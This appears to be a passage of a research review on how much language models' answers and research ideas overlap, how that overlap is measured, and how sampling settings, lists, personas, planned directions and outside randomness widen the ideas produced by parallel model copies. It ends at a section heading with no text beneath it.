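In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give varied answers to questions that have many good ones. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the paper reports detailed results for 25 of the models. The researchers measured how similar the answers were with an OpenAI embedding model.

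Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. When the models wrote a metaphor about time, their answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

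Some of the requests may have had few good answers. Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each request allowed, and 19% of their estimates were below three. But the similarity was still 0.80 for requests that at least one person thought had more than twenty reasonable answers, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

#### Shared topic

Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so their embeddings are close even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from Jiang and colleagues. They sorted the answers to each request into ideas, once with clustering algorithms and once with a language model that read the text. Pairs with different ideas had a median embedding similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these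 pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' original tests.

The original threshold therefore includes many pairs that don't share an idea, although a real excess remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how often similarity is higher for a pair of answers that share an idea than for a pair that don't. It is higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

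The Vendi score has the same problem. If ten different answers to one question have pairwise similarities of about 0.7, their score is about 3 instead of 10. A score of 3.1 could therefore come from heavy repetition or from ten ideas that are as different as the embedding model can measure. Thresholds don't transfer between embedding models either, so the 0.8 thresholds used by Si and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues are different standards.

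Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of the 25. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one model. The observed count of eight shows some mixing but is closer to the count for completely distinct models.

Neither team has a matched set of human answers, and people might also concentrate on "time is a river", which is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. Parikh compared the models' one-word answers with existing records of the examples people give for each category, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. Models therefore seem to concentrate more than people do, at least in short answers.

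A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the criticism. It describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. It also describes the two clusters as regions that stand out in a two-dimensional picture.

#### Wording, length and format

An embedding compresses a whole text into one point, and similarity between embeddings only partly matches people's judgments. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. Its correlation with the ratings for form was only 0.14.

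The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models from different families fell by 10%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 10%. The trend within a single model, which matters more for a team of copies, is more consistent. Distances fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. However, this trend comes from fifteen open-weight models answering chat requests, with extended reasoning turned off in those that had it.

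Text length can also distort distances. In a pilot study, Parikh found that an embedding measure ranked Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier among the models, but the distance came from its long-winded style and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it was among the more conventional models. In Qiu and colleagues' data, however, length was almost unrelated to embedding similarity. A fixed template for proposals is still an easy way to rule out the problem.

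A strict format can change the answers. When asked to name a painter in one word, Parikh's models mostly answered Picasso, but in free replies the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. A better approach is to let each copy write a full proposal and then have someone else briefly describe its method.

Varied wording can also raise embedding measures of diversity without adding ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

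#### Categories and labellers

Entropy can be calculated without embeddings, but it depends on how someone sorts the ideas into families. If a finer scheme splits the seven similar ideas in the 7, 1, 1 example into groups of 3, 2 and 2, the entropy of the same nine ideas rises from 0.99 to 2.20 bits, and the effective number of families rises from 2.0 to 4.6.

The two-cluster claim about time metaphors shows how much such choices matter. A language model labelled 750 new answers from 15 models by what each compared time to, and 80.5% used a river. A sculptor was the next most common image, at 18%, followed by a weaver at 14%. The effective number of images was 6.2. But 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of the rare images appeared only in those answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river and the effective number of images fell to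 1.9.

In the answers from the original study, the river appeared in 90% and weaving images in only 3%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that there was one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. They also found that time was among the least varied of twelve topics. For someone planning a team of copies, one idea in 80% to 90% of answers is still severe overlap, but the rare images show that alternatives do appear.

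Sorting hundreds of proposals by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model to label them. This works well on clear cases. When a second reader labelled 100 answers from each of the two sets without seeing the first labels, the main image it named was among the original labels for all 100 answers in one set and 96 in the other. But naming the image in a metaphor is easier than sorting research methods. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort user requests into types, people agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

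A model may also fail to sort some ideas. For the reworded metaphor prompts, the share of answers that fitted no category rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. This lowers the most common idea's share of all answers even if nothing else changes. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite evidence that models prefer text resembling their own when they judge quality. It would be safest to use a labeller from a different model family than the copies, have a person check about a hundred labels, and report the share of ideas left unsorted.

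### A minimum set of measures

No single number is reliable, but three measures cover most of what a laboratory needs to know about a team of copies.

| Measure | What it is for | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ideas in the largest family, and effective number of families | How concentrated the ideas are | Sorting rule, agreement between two labellers, share left unsorted |
| Curve of new families against ideas sampled | Whether more copies would still add families | Number of ideas, number of families seen only once |
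| Vendi score of short method descriptions in a fixed template | How different the ideas are in meaning | Embedding model, number of ideas |

Su and colleagues' tests favoured a measure called graph entropy. The Vendi score came second among their general recommendations, but its result is easier to explain.

Each measure needs baselines with the same number of ideas as the copies' set. One baseline should be a set of human proposals or papers on the same topic, put into the same template and rewritten in the same way. The Vendi score also needs a set of ideas that a person has judged to be different, which shows the highest score the embedding model is likely to give on that topic. Splitting the copies' own ideas into two random halves and comparing the results shows how much of any difference could be due to chance.

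A laboratory that uses only one measure should sort the ideas into families by hand and report the share in the largest family. This requires no embedding model, and anyone with the list of ideas can check the result.

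## How much AI-generated research ideas overlap

In three large comparisons, language models' ideas overlapped more than people's did. The gap ranged from 7.5% to more than half. The studies differed in what they counted, what the copies read and which people served as the baseline, so the figures can't simply be averaged.

### An early count of duplicates

In 2024, Si and colleagues used an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate ideas on seven topics in prompting research. After they removed duplicates, only 5% of the ideas remained, about 200 per topic. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

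Three published pairs show which ideas the similarity threshold of 0.8 removes and which it keeps. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both break a question into smaller and smaller parts and combine the model's confidence in each part. Their similarity is 0.81, so the rule removes the later one. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have a model consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from the spread. Their similarity is 0.77, so the rule keeps both, although most readers would call them one idea. The methods in the third pair, with a similarity of 0.70, are related but different. One adjusts the width of a confidence interval to suit the question, and the other tracks how the model's confidence changes as it works through the question.

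A threshold of 0.75 would catch the second pair and leave fewer than 200 ideas. But the rule can also remove too much, because it compares each idea with every earlier one, including those it has removed. Suppose idea B resembles idea A, and idea C resembles B but not A. The rule removes both B and C, although C differs from A, the only idea left. The shared topic and template also make different ideas look more similar. So the true number of distinct ideas per topic could be well below or well above 200.

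The agent could also see the titles of its earlier ideas, so independent copies that can't see each other's titles would probably repeat more ideas than it did.

The study has no matching count for people because its 49 human authors each wrote one idea. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Kornish and Ulrich, who found that people who generate ideas independently rarely repeat each other, even in narrow domains.

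Ideas can each score well even when they overlap. In Si and colleagues' study, expert reviewers rated the AI ideas about 0.8 points higher for novelty than the human ideas on a ten-point scale. Each reviewer read only two to seven ideas, so none could see how many near-copies an idea had.

### AI ideas and published papers

Tang and Yang ran the largest comparison, covering 219,655 valid ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields. In each run, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for one new idea.

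The models worked inside five agent frameworks, which are programs that set a model's steps and prompts. The simplest uses a single prompt to get an idea. The others have the model criticise and revise its idea, split the work into stages, hold a discussion between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", or run a tournament between competing hypotheses. All but the simplest can search the literature. One framework's prompt includes a request for an idea "unlike anything seen before".

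| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Which human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite a starting paper |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite a starting paper |

The AI ideas had less breadth than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, by 0.023 to 0.047. In mathematics they had more breadth by 0.008, which could be due to chance. Mathematics matched the other fields on the other two measures, as its AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did and covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

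More elaborate frameworks helped little, and their ranking depended on the measure. ResearchAgent, which works in stages, had the highest breadth at 0.570 but covered the smallest share of the next year's keywords, 23.4%. The single prompt covered the largest share, 33.1%. So ideas can differ widely in meaning and still miss the topics a field is about to take up.

In one example, Tang and Yang gave the model Gemma 4 five papers on learning from graphs, including one on random walks and one on polynomial methods. Each of the five frameworks then produced one idea, and all five ideas built on random walks, polynomial layers or both. Across the whole study, 90% of ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question.

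### How large a 7.5% gap is

The gap in breadth is 0.045, or 7.5% of the human figure. For ten ideas in which every pair is equally similar, a gap of this size would lower the Vendi score from about 6.5 to 6.0, a loss of half a distinct idea out of ten. The gaps in the other two rows of the table are larger, at just over a fifth of the human figures.

The 7.5% is probably too low for a team of copies. Tang and Yang drew 11,520 sets of starting papers, an average of 74 sets per research area, so most ideas in an area started from different papers. Copies that all receive the same papers should overlap more.

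Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, measured how reading papers affects the overlap among 45,000 machine-learning ideas from ten open-weight models. Each model received sets of eight papers, chosen in five different ways, and wrote five ideas per set. Ideas from the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% closer together than ideas written without papers. For four of the five ways of choosing papers, ideas pooled from different sets were 10.2% to 18.1% further apart than ideas written without papers. The fifth method picked papers along a chain of citations, so its sets resembled each other, and pooling them did not increase the distance between ideas.

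In absolute terms, the average distance was 0.035 to 0.078 lower within a set than across sets. Subtracting that from Tang and Yang's 0.554 would put copies given the same reading about 13% to 21% below the human papers. This estimate is crude because the two studies used different embedding models. Bisht and colleagues also found that reading matters a great deal. Hypotheses about different papers had an average similarity of 0.30 to 0.39, while different models' hypotheses about the same paper reached 0.64 to 0.70.

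Copies with the same reading list also tend to rely on the same paper in it. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the finished idea changed. For any given part of an idea, such as its approach, two ideas from the same set had the same most influential paper about 40% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected if each of the eight papers were equally likely to be the most influential. Order also mattered, since the paper at the top of the list had 22% to 35% of the total influence even after the researchers shuffled the papers.

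### Whether published papers are a fair baseline

Published papers probably overstate how varied people's ideas are. Journals seldom publish the same finding twice, so many repeated human ideas are never counted, whereas nobody removed the repeats among the AI ideas. The design of the comparison also makes the papers look more varied. Ideas that each draw on five papers tend to lie somewhere between those papers, and so closer together than the papers themselves.

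The comparison with later work has a similar problem. The agents received all five starting papers as the topic, but a later paper counted if it cited just one of them, perhaps only for a tool or a dataset, so it could be about something quite different.

Embeddings can also widen the measured gap between people and models, because people word the same idea in more ways than a model does. In a study of product ideas, Deng and colleagues found that the standardised gap between people and GPT-4o was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large with one embedding measure as with category counts. Tang and Yang reduced this problem by having one model restate every paper and idea in the same format before measuring.

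The right baseline also depends on the question. Published papers come from thousands of people with different training, equipment and funders, so they are the right comparison for asking whether AI agents are narrowing science as a whole. A laboratory choosing between six copies of a model and six employees needs proposals that people wrote for the same brief, because the ideas of six colleagues who read the same papers would probably overlap more than those of a whole field.

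### What kinds of ideas models propose

Distances show how far apart ideas are but not what they have in common. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas by type instead. They used a model to identify the central idea of each of 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, along with the four to eight earlier studies that likely led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and wrote a new idea for each paper.

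The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini give every idea two labels, each chosen from seven options. The first is the reason the study is worth doing, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or two literatures that nobody has connected. The second is the kind of contribution, such as a formal derivation, a new tool or a synthesis of existing methods. On a test set of 150 papers, the model's labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers (a kappa of 0.84 for reasons and 0.81 for contributions, where 1 is perfect agreement).

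| | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that aim to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Ideas whose contribution is a synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Effective number of reasons, out of seven | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Effective number of kinds of contribution, out of seven | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

The effective numbers come from the entropies in the paper. People used almost all the options about equally, while the models mostly proposed joining things together. In the paper's one-sentence summaries of the ideas, the main verb was "integrate" in 34% of ideas from two of the models and 2% of human ideas. It was "replace" in 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of human ideas.

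If those rates held on a single project, a hundred copies would have about a 60% chance of including at least one proposal to replace something, about the same as ten people. The copies do produce this type of idea, but so rarely that running more of them is an inefficient way to get one.

A model's ideas can overlap even when its individual proposals are good. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human papers on how precisely they identified a limiting factor, and they sounded less generic. But about 35% of them would need a different reason to match the spread of reasons in the human papers.

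The task may have encouraged the models to combine ideas from different papers. The prompt gave each model a handful of papers and asked it to find gaps across them, which is easy to answer by joining the papers. The human authors had no such prompt, and they could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and reviewers. However, the preference for combining persisted when Chen and colleagues tried other prompts. Replacing abstracts with summaries of the full papers moved the two models they tested further from the spread of human ideas.

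The labels are also broad. Two proposals to connect separate literatures may use completely different methods, and a laboratory would count them as two idea families. The study therefore shows that a model approaches many different problems in the same way, but not how often copies working on one problem propose the same experiment.

### Independent sessions and independent people

In the closest test of parallel copies, Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions with matching instructions. They excluded people who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, since some might have been using a chatbot. A model then labelled each idea by the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, giving 810 possible combinations.

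The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 89. A second labelling model gave 224 and 90, so the result doesn't depend on one labeller. The researchers also counted distinct ideas using an embedding threshold of 0.8, and found that 98.8% of the human ideas were distinct, compared with 47.8% of GPT-4o's. This gives the human figure that Si and colleagues lacked, though they used a different embedding model and studied a different kind of idea.

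The gap arose because GPT-4o sessions started with more similar ideas than people did. Within a session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at the same rate, about one per idea. But the first ideas of ten randomly chosen people covered nine combinations on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered six.

The people were paid online participants with varied backgrounds. Researchers in one field have read far more of the same work, so the gap could be smaller for research proposals. It could also be larger, because a research prompt usually contains papers, and giving copies the same papers makes their ideas more similar. None of these studies gave the same research brief to enough independent copies and independent researchers to settle this.

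### Newer models

Most of the evidence comes from models that laboratories have since replaced. Four of Tang and Yang's five models were open-weight, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs. GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five, 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. It covered only 7.3% of the next year's keywords, but a small set of ideas covers fewer keywords regardless of the model, and the matching human papers covered only 14.2%.

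When Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 63 combinations and GPT-5.6 Sol covered 68, compared with 89 for GPT-4o. The first ideas of ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one for each of the three labels, so separate GPT-5.6 Sol sessions started with nearly the same product. The researchers suspect that training newer models for reliability and instruction-following concentrates them on fewer starting points, but they didn't test this.

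Larger models and longer reasoning didn't widen the range of ideas in Chen and colleagues' study. In each of the three families where they tested a smaller and a larger model, the larger one gave a narrower range of reasons for its ideas. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share of ideas that aimed to connect separate work from 50% to 71% in Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested extended reasoning this way in only those two models, and neither is among the strongest reasoning models.

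Wang and colleagues, however, compared 2025 and 2026 releases from four open-weight families and found that when the models had no papers to read, the newer ones' ideas were further apart by 0.027 on average. That is a little over half of Tang and Yang's gap between AI ideas and human papers. When the models had papers, the variety of their ideas hardly changed between releases. The families also differed, with Qwen's ideas becoming more varied and Nemotron's less varied.

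*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) tests agents, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on research in quantitative finance. The agents proposed trading signals over several rounds, and the benchmark measured how closely the signals from each round were correlated. The average correlation was 0.31 and 0.37 for the two GPT models, and 0.62 and 0.54 for the other two models. By round 6, GPT-6.1 Sol was still proposing about 15 hypotheses, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was down to six. One agent wrote each set of candidates together, so these results reflect variety within a copy more than variety between copies. The two can differ greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions added new categories almost as fast as people did, yet nearly all of them began with the same idea.

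## Sampling settings and prompts that spread one model's ideas

A laboratory can change what its copies propose by altering the sampling settings or the prompt, without retraining the model. Researchers have tested this mostly on slogans, short stories, chat replies, product ideas and unusual uses for everyday objects. Very few experiments have used research ideas.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared most of the options on one scale in *Gacha Decoding*. They collected 256 answers to each prompt from Claude Opus 4.8 and had a language model judge the quality of each. They kept only the answers that reached 95% of the average quality of Claude's ordinary answers to that prompt, then calculated the Vendi score of the answers they kept.

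| Method | Vendi score, chat | Vendi score, stories | Stories that passed the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.8 | 5.5 | 80% |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.9 | 6.1 | 97% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 47% |
| Personas | 5.5 | 8.4 | 84% |
| List of answers in one reply | 7.9 | 5.7 | 19% |
| Choices by outside dice | 13.1 | 11.8 | 98% |

The random-string method puts different meaningless characters in each prompt, and the model must let them influence its answer. Results for GPT-5.5 were similar, except that verbalized sampling beat personas.

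### Temperature

Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but it mostly changes wording. A proposal to filter training data can begin in hundreds of ways, and only a few of its tokens determine which method it describes. A higher temperature flattens the probability distribution at every token, so the text tends to become incoherent before the range of methods grows much.

When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5, its 990 product ideas covered 97 combinations of goal, need and product form, up from 89. That is still less than half the human total. At a temperature of 2, much of the output was garbled. Geng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Going from 1 to 1.5 raised its diversity on chat, measured by Vendi score, from 2.6 to 3.1, but the share of stories that passed the quality check fell from 75% to 52%.

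A low temperature narrows the range of ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, GPT-4o's diversity score was 0.679 at a temperature of 1 and 0.618 at zero. But diversity does not always rise with temperature. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found more varied ideas at 0.3 and 1.0 than at 0.7. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that outputs stay similar even at high temperatures, and they trace part of this similarity to the markers that chat programs place around a user's request.

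Many of the strongest models also restrict control over temperature. GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do not allow changes to it while extended reasoning is on. Where the setting is available, a laboratory should leave it near 1 and use other methods to vary the ideas.

### Several ideas in one answer

When a model is asked for ten ideas in one request, it can read the ideas it has already written and avoid repeating them, whereas ten separate requests draw independently from the same narrow distribution. The single request also costs less, because the model processes the instructions and papers only once. Fixation on earlier ideas makes the list less varied, but with recent models the first ideas from separate sessions are often even more alike.

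Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared ways of getting several answers from one model on equal budgets. Answers were more varied, at similar quality, when the model listed them in one response or wrote them one after another with the earlier ones in view than when it generated each one independently.

Asking for a list works badly when each item is a long text. In Geng and colleagues' test, only 19% of Claude's listed stories passed the quality check. Research proposals are long too, so it is probably better to ask for a list of one-sentence ideas and have a separate copy expand each one. Lists from different copies will also overlap, because each copy still starts from the same distribution.

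Verbalized sampling adds one thing to a list, which is a probability for each answer. A typical prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, or for five answers that each have a probability below 10%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, introduced the method along with a theory built on raters' preference for conventional answers, which they confirmed in 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers. In the theory, the reward during post-training is therefore

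reward = true quality + α × ln p

where p is the probability that the pre-trained model gives the answer, and α measures the raters' taste for the typical. Post-training maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pre-trained model. Among equally good answers, the resulting probabilities are proportional to p^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, so likely answers become more likely.

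If α equaled β, γ would be 2 and post-training would square the probabilities. In the lopsided field, the 60% family would rise to 96% and the ten 4% families would fall to 0.4% each. Nine copies would then reach 1.4 families on average instead of 4.1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical reply to a request for a joke is one very common joke, while the typical reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied set. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 named US states with probabilities that closely matched how often the states appear in a large body of training text, while direct requests mostly returned California and Texas. In creative writing, asking for answers with probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly.

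Later comparisons suggest that most of this gain comes from the list. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, plain lists beat verbalized sampling on chat for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although verbalized sampling did better on stories. The experiment used tuned list lengths and drew far more answers per prompt than earlier tests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of all correct answers that each method found. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% with a plain list and 87% with verbalized sampling, while Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%. The probabilities are easy to request, but nobody has checked whether they are meaningful for research methods.

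A laboratory that uses either kind of list should use a random number generator to choose from it. When Geng and colleagues asked Claude to choose at random from its own options, it favoured the ones near the middle of the list, and the Vendi score for chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3.

### Instructions to differ

A copy can also try to avoid common answers without seeing what the others wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with six ways of generating ideas, each with and without an instruction to be different. They ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on twelve prompts, four for short stories, five for unusual uses of objects and three for slogans. Each combination of model, prompt, method and instruction produced 150 outputs, for a total of 64,800.

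All the prompts asked for a novel and appropriate response. Half of them also told the model to make it "stand out from other responses that might be generated" for the task. For copies working independently, this instruction raised the average pairwise distance by 0.06 for Claude, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.4. Without it, the distance averaged about 0.36 across models and tasks. The instruction also raised automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the whole run used about 10% more tokens.

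The gain is modest, partly because every copy receives the same sentence. If they all avoid the most obvious idea, they may arrive at the second most obvious one. Ibrahim and colleagues also sorted the outputs into 12 to 15 groups by meaning and used entropy to measure how evenly they were spread. In about a fifth of the resampled comparisons, the full set of 150 outputs with the extra sentence was spread less evenly than the outputs without it.

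More elaborate instructions don't seem to work better than short ones. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, ran 25 prompts for 81 design problems on five models. Some prompts followed established creativity methods, such as TRIZ, a procedure for engineering inventions. These beat the plain prompts, but the most novel ideas came mainly from short prompts that asked the model to go beyond obvious answers and be wild or playful. Novelty meant embedding distance from the plain prompts' ideas, so a useless idea could score well. The ideas also stayed similar across the five models and leaned strongly toward digital technology.

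### Personas

A persona is a sentence or two in the prompt that tells a copy to answer as a particular person, and each copy can have a different one. Deng and colleagues see personas as a way to give each copy a limited, personal viewpoint like a human's.

Researchers gave 99 GPT-4o sessions personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs, and another 99 sessions personas drawn at random from a public collection of 200,000, such as a retired politician who once campaigned for library funding. Ideas from the entrepreneur personas covered 164 combinations, while ideas from the random personas covered 208, the same number as ideas from 99 real people. Famous innovators resemble one another in the model's training text, which may be why their personas produced less varied ideas.

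Personas made sessions differ more from one another but reduced the variety within each session. A session with a random persona added 0.88 new categories per idea, compared with 1.02 without one. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before expanding them. With 83 sessions in each condition, the model covered 240 combinations when given both personas and this procedure, compared with 196 for people. The same procedure, without personas, did not improve people's results.

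The combination also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose sessions nearly all start from the same product. Its coverage rose from 68 combinations to 263. So a newer model's narrow starting point doesn't mean it lacks other ideas.

Personas can change the style of answers more than their content. When models answered as a poet, for example, the number of distinct ideas barely rose. A library campaigner persona may be a useful starting point for a fitness product but is unlikely to suggest a new training algorithm. Deng and colleagues advise judging a set of personas by how widely the first ideas vary across sessions, which a laboratory can check with a few hundred short requests.

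### Planned directions

In this method, the model first divides the possible answers into broad directions, and each copy then works in one of them. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single planning call to get five directions, then generated 30 outputs in each, for a total of 150. In that call, they prompted the model for directions that differ in content, are broad enough for many answers and don't name a specific answer.

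The table shows how much each method increases average pairwise distance compared with independent copies given the plain prompt. All three methods include the instruction to stand out.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tokens for GPT-5.4, relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Planned directions | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.61 |
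| Other copies' earlier answers, best version | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 3.71 |

With planned directions, seven or eight outputs were, on average, spread as evenly over the groups of meaning as all 150 from the plain prompt. Copies told only to stand out needed about 18 outputs.

#### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory wants ten copies to propose ways to train a small language model in school mathematics, using 1,000 worked solutions and a million unsolved problems. The planning request could read:

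> Ten researchers will each write one proposal on the question below, without seeing one another's work. Divide the possible methods into five directions that differ in how the method works, not just in wording, scale or model. Each direction must leave room for many proposals, and none may describe a finished experiment. Write one sentence of instruction for each direction.

The planner might return these directions. The last column shows a proposal that each could lead to.

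| Direction | Instruction to the copy | Possible proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Use the model's own answers as training material. | Train on answers that most of 20 attempts agree on. |
| Data filtering | Decide which unsolved problems are worth using. | Keep the problems on which the attempts disagree. |
| Consistency | Train on the unsolved problems without any answers. | Reward the same result for two wordings of one problem. |
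| Checking | Use the worked solutions to learn to judge answers. | Train a second model to find the first wrong step. |
| New problems | Make new examples from the worked solutions. | Change the numbers in a solution and recalculate it. |

Each copy then receives the question, the sentence about standing out and one instruction. Copies 1 and 6 work on self-training, copies 2 and 7 on data filtering, and so on. All ten copies can start without anyone reading proposals first.

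Suppose the lopsided field is divided into five directions. The first contains the 60% family and two of the 4% families, and the other four contain two 4% families each. Ten copies without assigned directions reach 4.4 of the eleven families on average. Two copies in each direction reach 7.2 on average, if every copy follows its instruction and the families within a direction keep their relative probabilities.

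The method depends on the quality of the plan, because no copy will explore a direction that the planner leaves out. Ibrahim and colleagues made such omissions more likely by prompting the planner to favor balanced groups over rare edge cases. A laboratory looking for unusual methods should change that instruction. Because each direction gets an equal share of the copies, a poor one takes up a fifth of them. This matters more in research than in writing slogans, since a weak research direction can waste weeks of computing rather than a few words.

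### Showing copies earlier ideas

A copy can avoid earlier ideas more precisely if it can read them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four ways of showing copies earlier answers. In each, the model wrote 150 answers and then 150 new ones. In the first three, each copy read only its own first answer, or its own and those of one or two other copies, before writing its second. In the fourth, every copy read the same three answers, chosen to represent the whole set.

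Letting each copy of GPT-5.4 read two other copies' answers produced about the same average distance between answers as planned directions, but used 3.71 times the tokens of the plain prompt, compared with 1.61 times for planned directions. Across models, it prevented near-copies better than planned directions did, because each new answer moved away from specific neighbours. Showing every copy the same three answers worked less well. It pushed them all away from the same places, and adding the instruction to stand out made their answers less evenly spread across the groups of meaning.

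Token costs matter less in research than in slogan writing. If a proposal costs $1 to write and its experiments cost $1,000, then multiplying the writing cost by 3.71 adds only $2.71. The main drawback is the wait for a first round of ideas. A long list of earlier ideas may also stop helping, as it did for Si and colleagues' agent.

### Choices by outside dice

Geng and colleagues' method, which had the highest scores in the first table, uses a random number generator instead of the model to make random choices. For a chat request, the model names four decisions that will shape the answer and lists at least 24 options for the first. The generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision based on that choice. After the fourth decision, the model lists eight complete plans, the generator picks one, and a fresh copy of the model writes the answer.

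With 24 options at each step and eight final plans, there are about 2.7 million possible paths. The method works even with the model's randomness switched off. In tests on models of different sizes, it gave more variety with models that were better at following instructions. But it needs about seven calls per answer, and some of the extra variety comes from worse answers. In chat, 80% of Claude's answers using the method passed the quality check, compared with 95% for ordinary requests.

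The researchers tried the dice method on one scientific task, designing proteins that bind to eight targets. GPT-5.5 wrote descriptions of candidate proteins, and another model turned them into structures. Among the designs that a structure-prediction program rated as likely to bind, those from the dice method had the most varied shapes. For PD-1, a target in cancer treatment, lists and verbalized sampling produced only one type of fold, while the dice method also found a mixed type. No laboratory experiment tested whether the proteins bind.

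### Training for variety

Training a model to give more varied answers is the most expensive option. Reinforcement learning can reward answers both for quality and for differing from other answers to the same prompt. Other approaches use more varied training examples or penalise the model for concentrating probability on a few outputs.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a diversity reward. The trained model wrote more varied stories at a temperature of 0.8 than the original did at 1.2. Part of that comparison used the same reward the model was trained to increase, so it may overstate the method's benefit.

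Only those who can train the model can use this option, and the reward is hard to design for research. A bonus for distance alone would favour strange proposals, and the value of a research idea is unclear until someone tests it. If the reward relies on embeddings, the model could also learn to vary the wording without varying the ideas.

### Tests on research ideas

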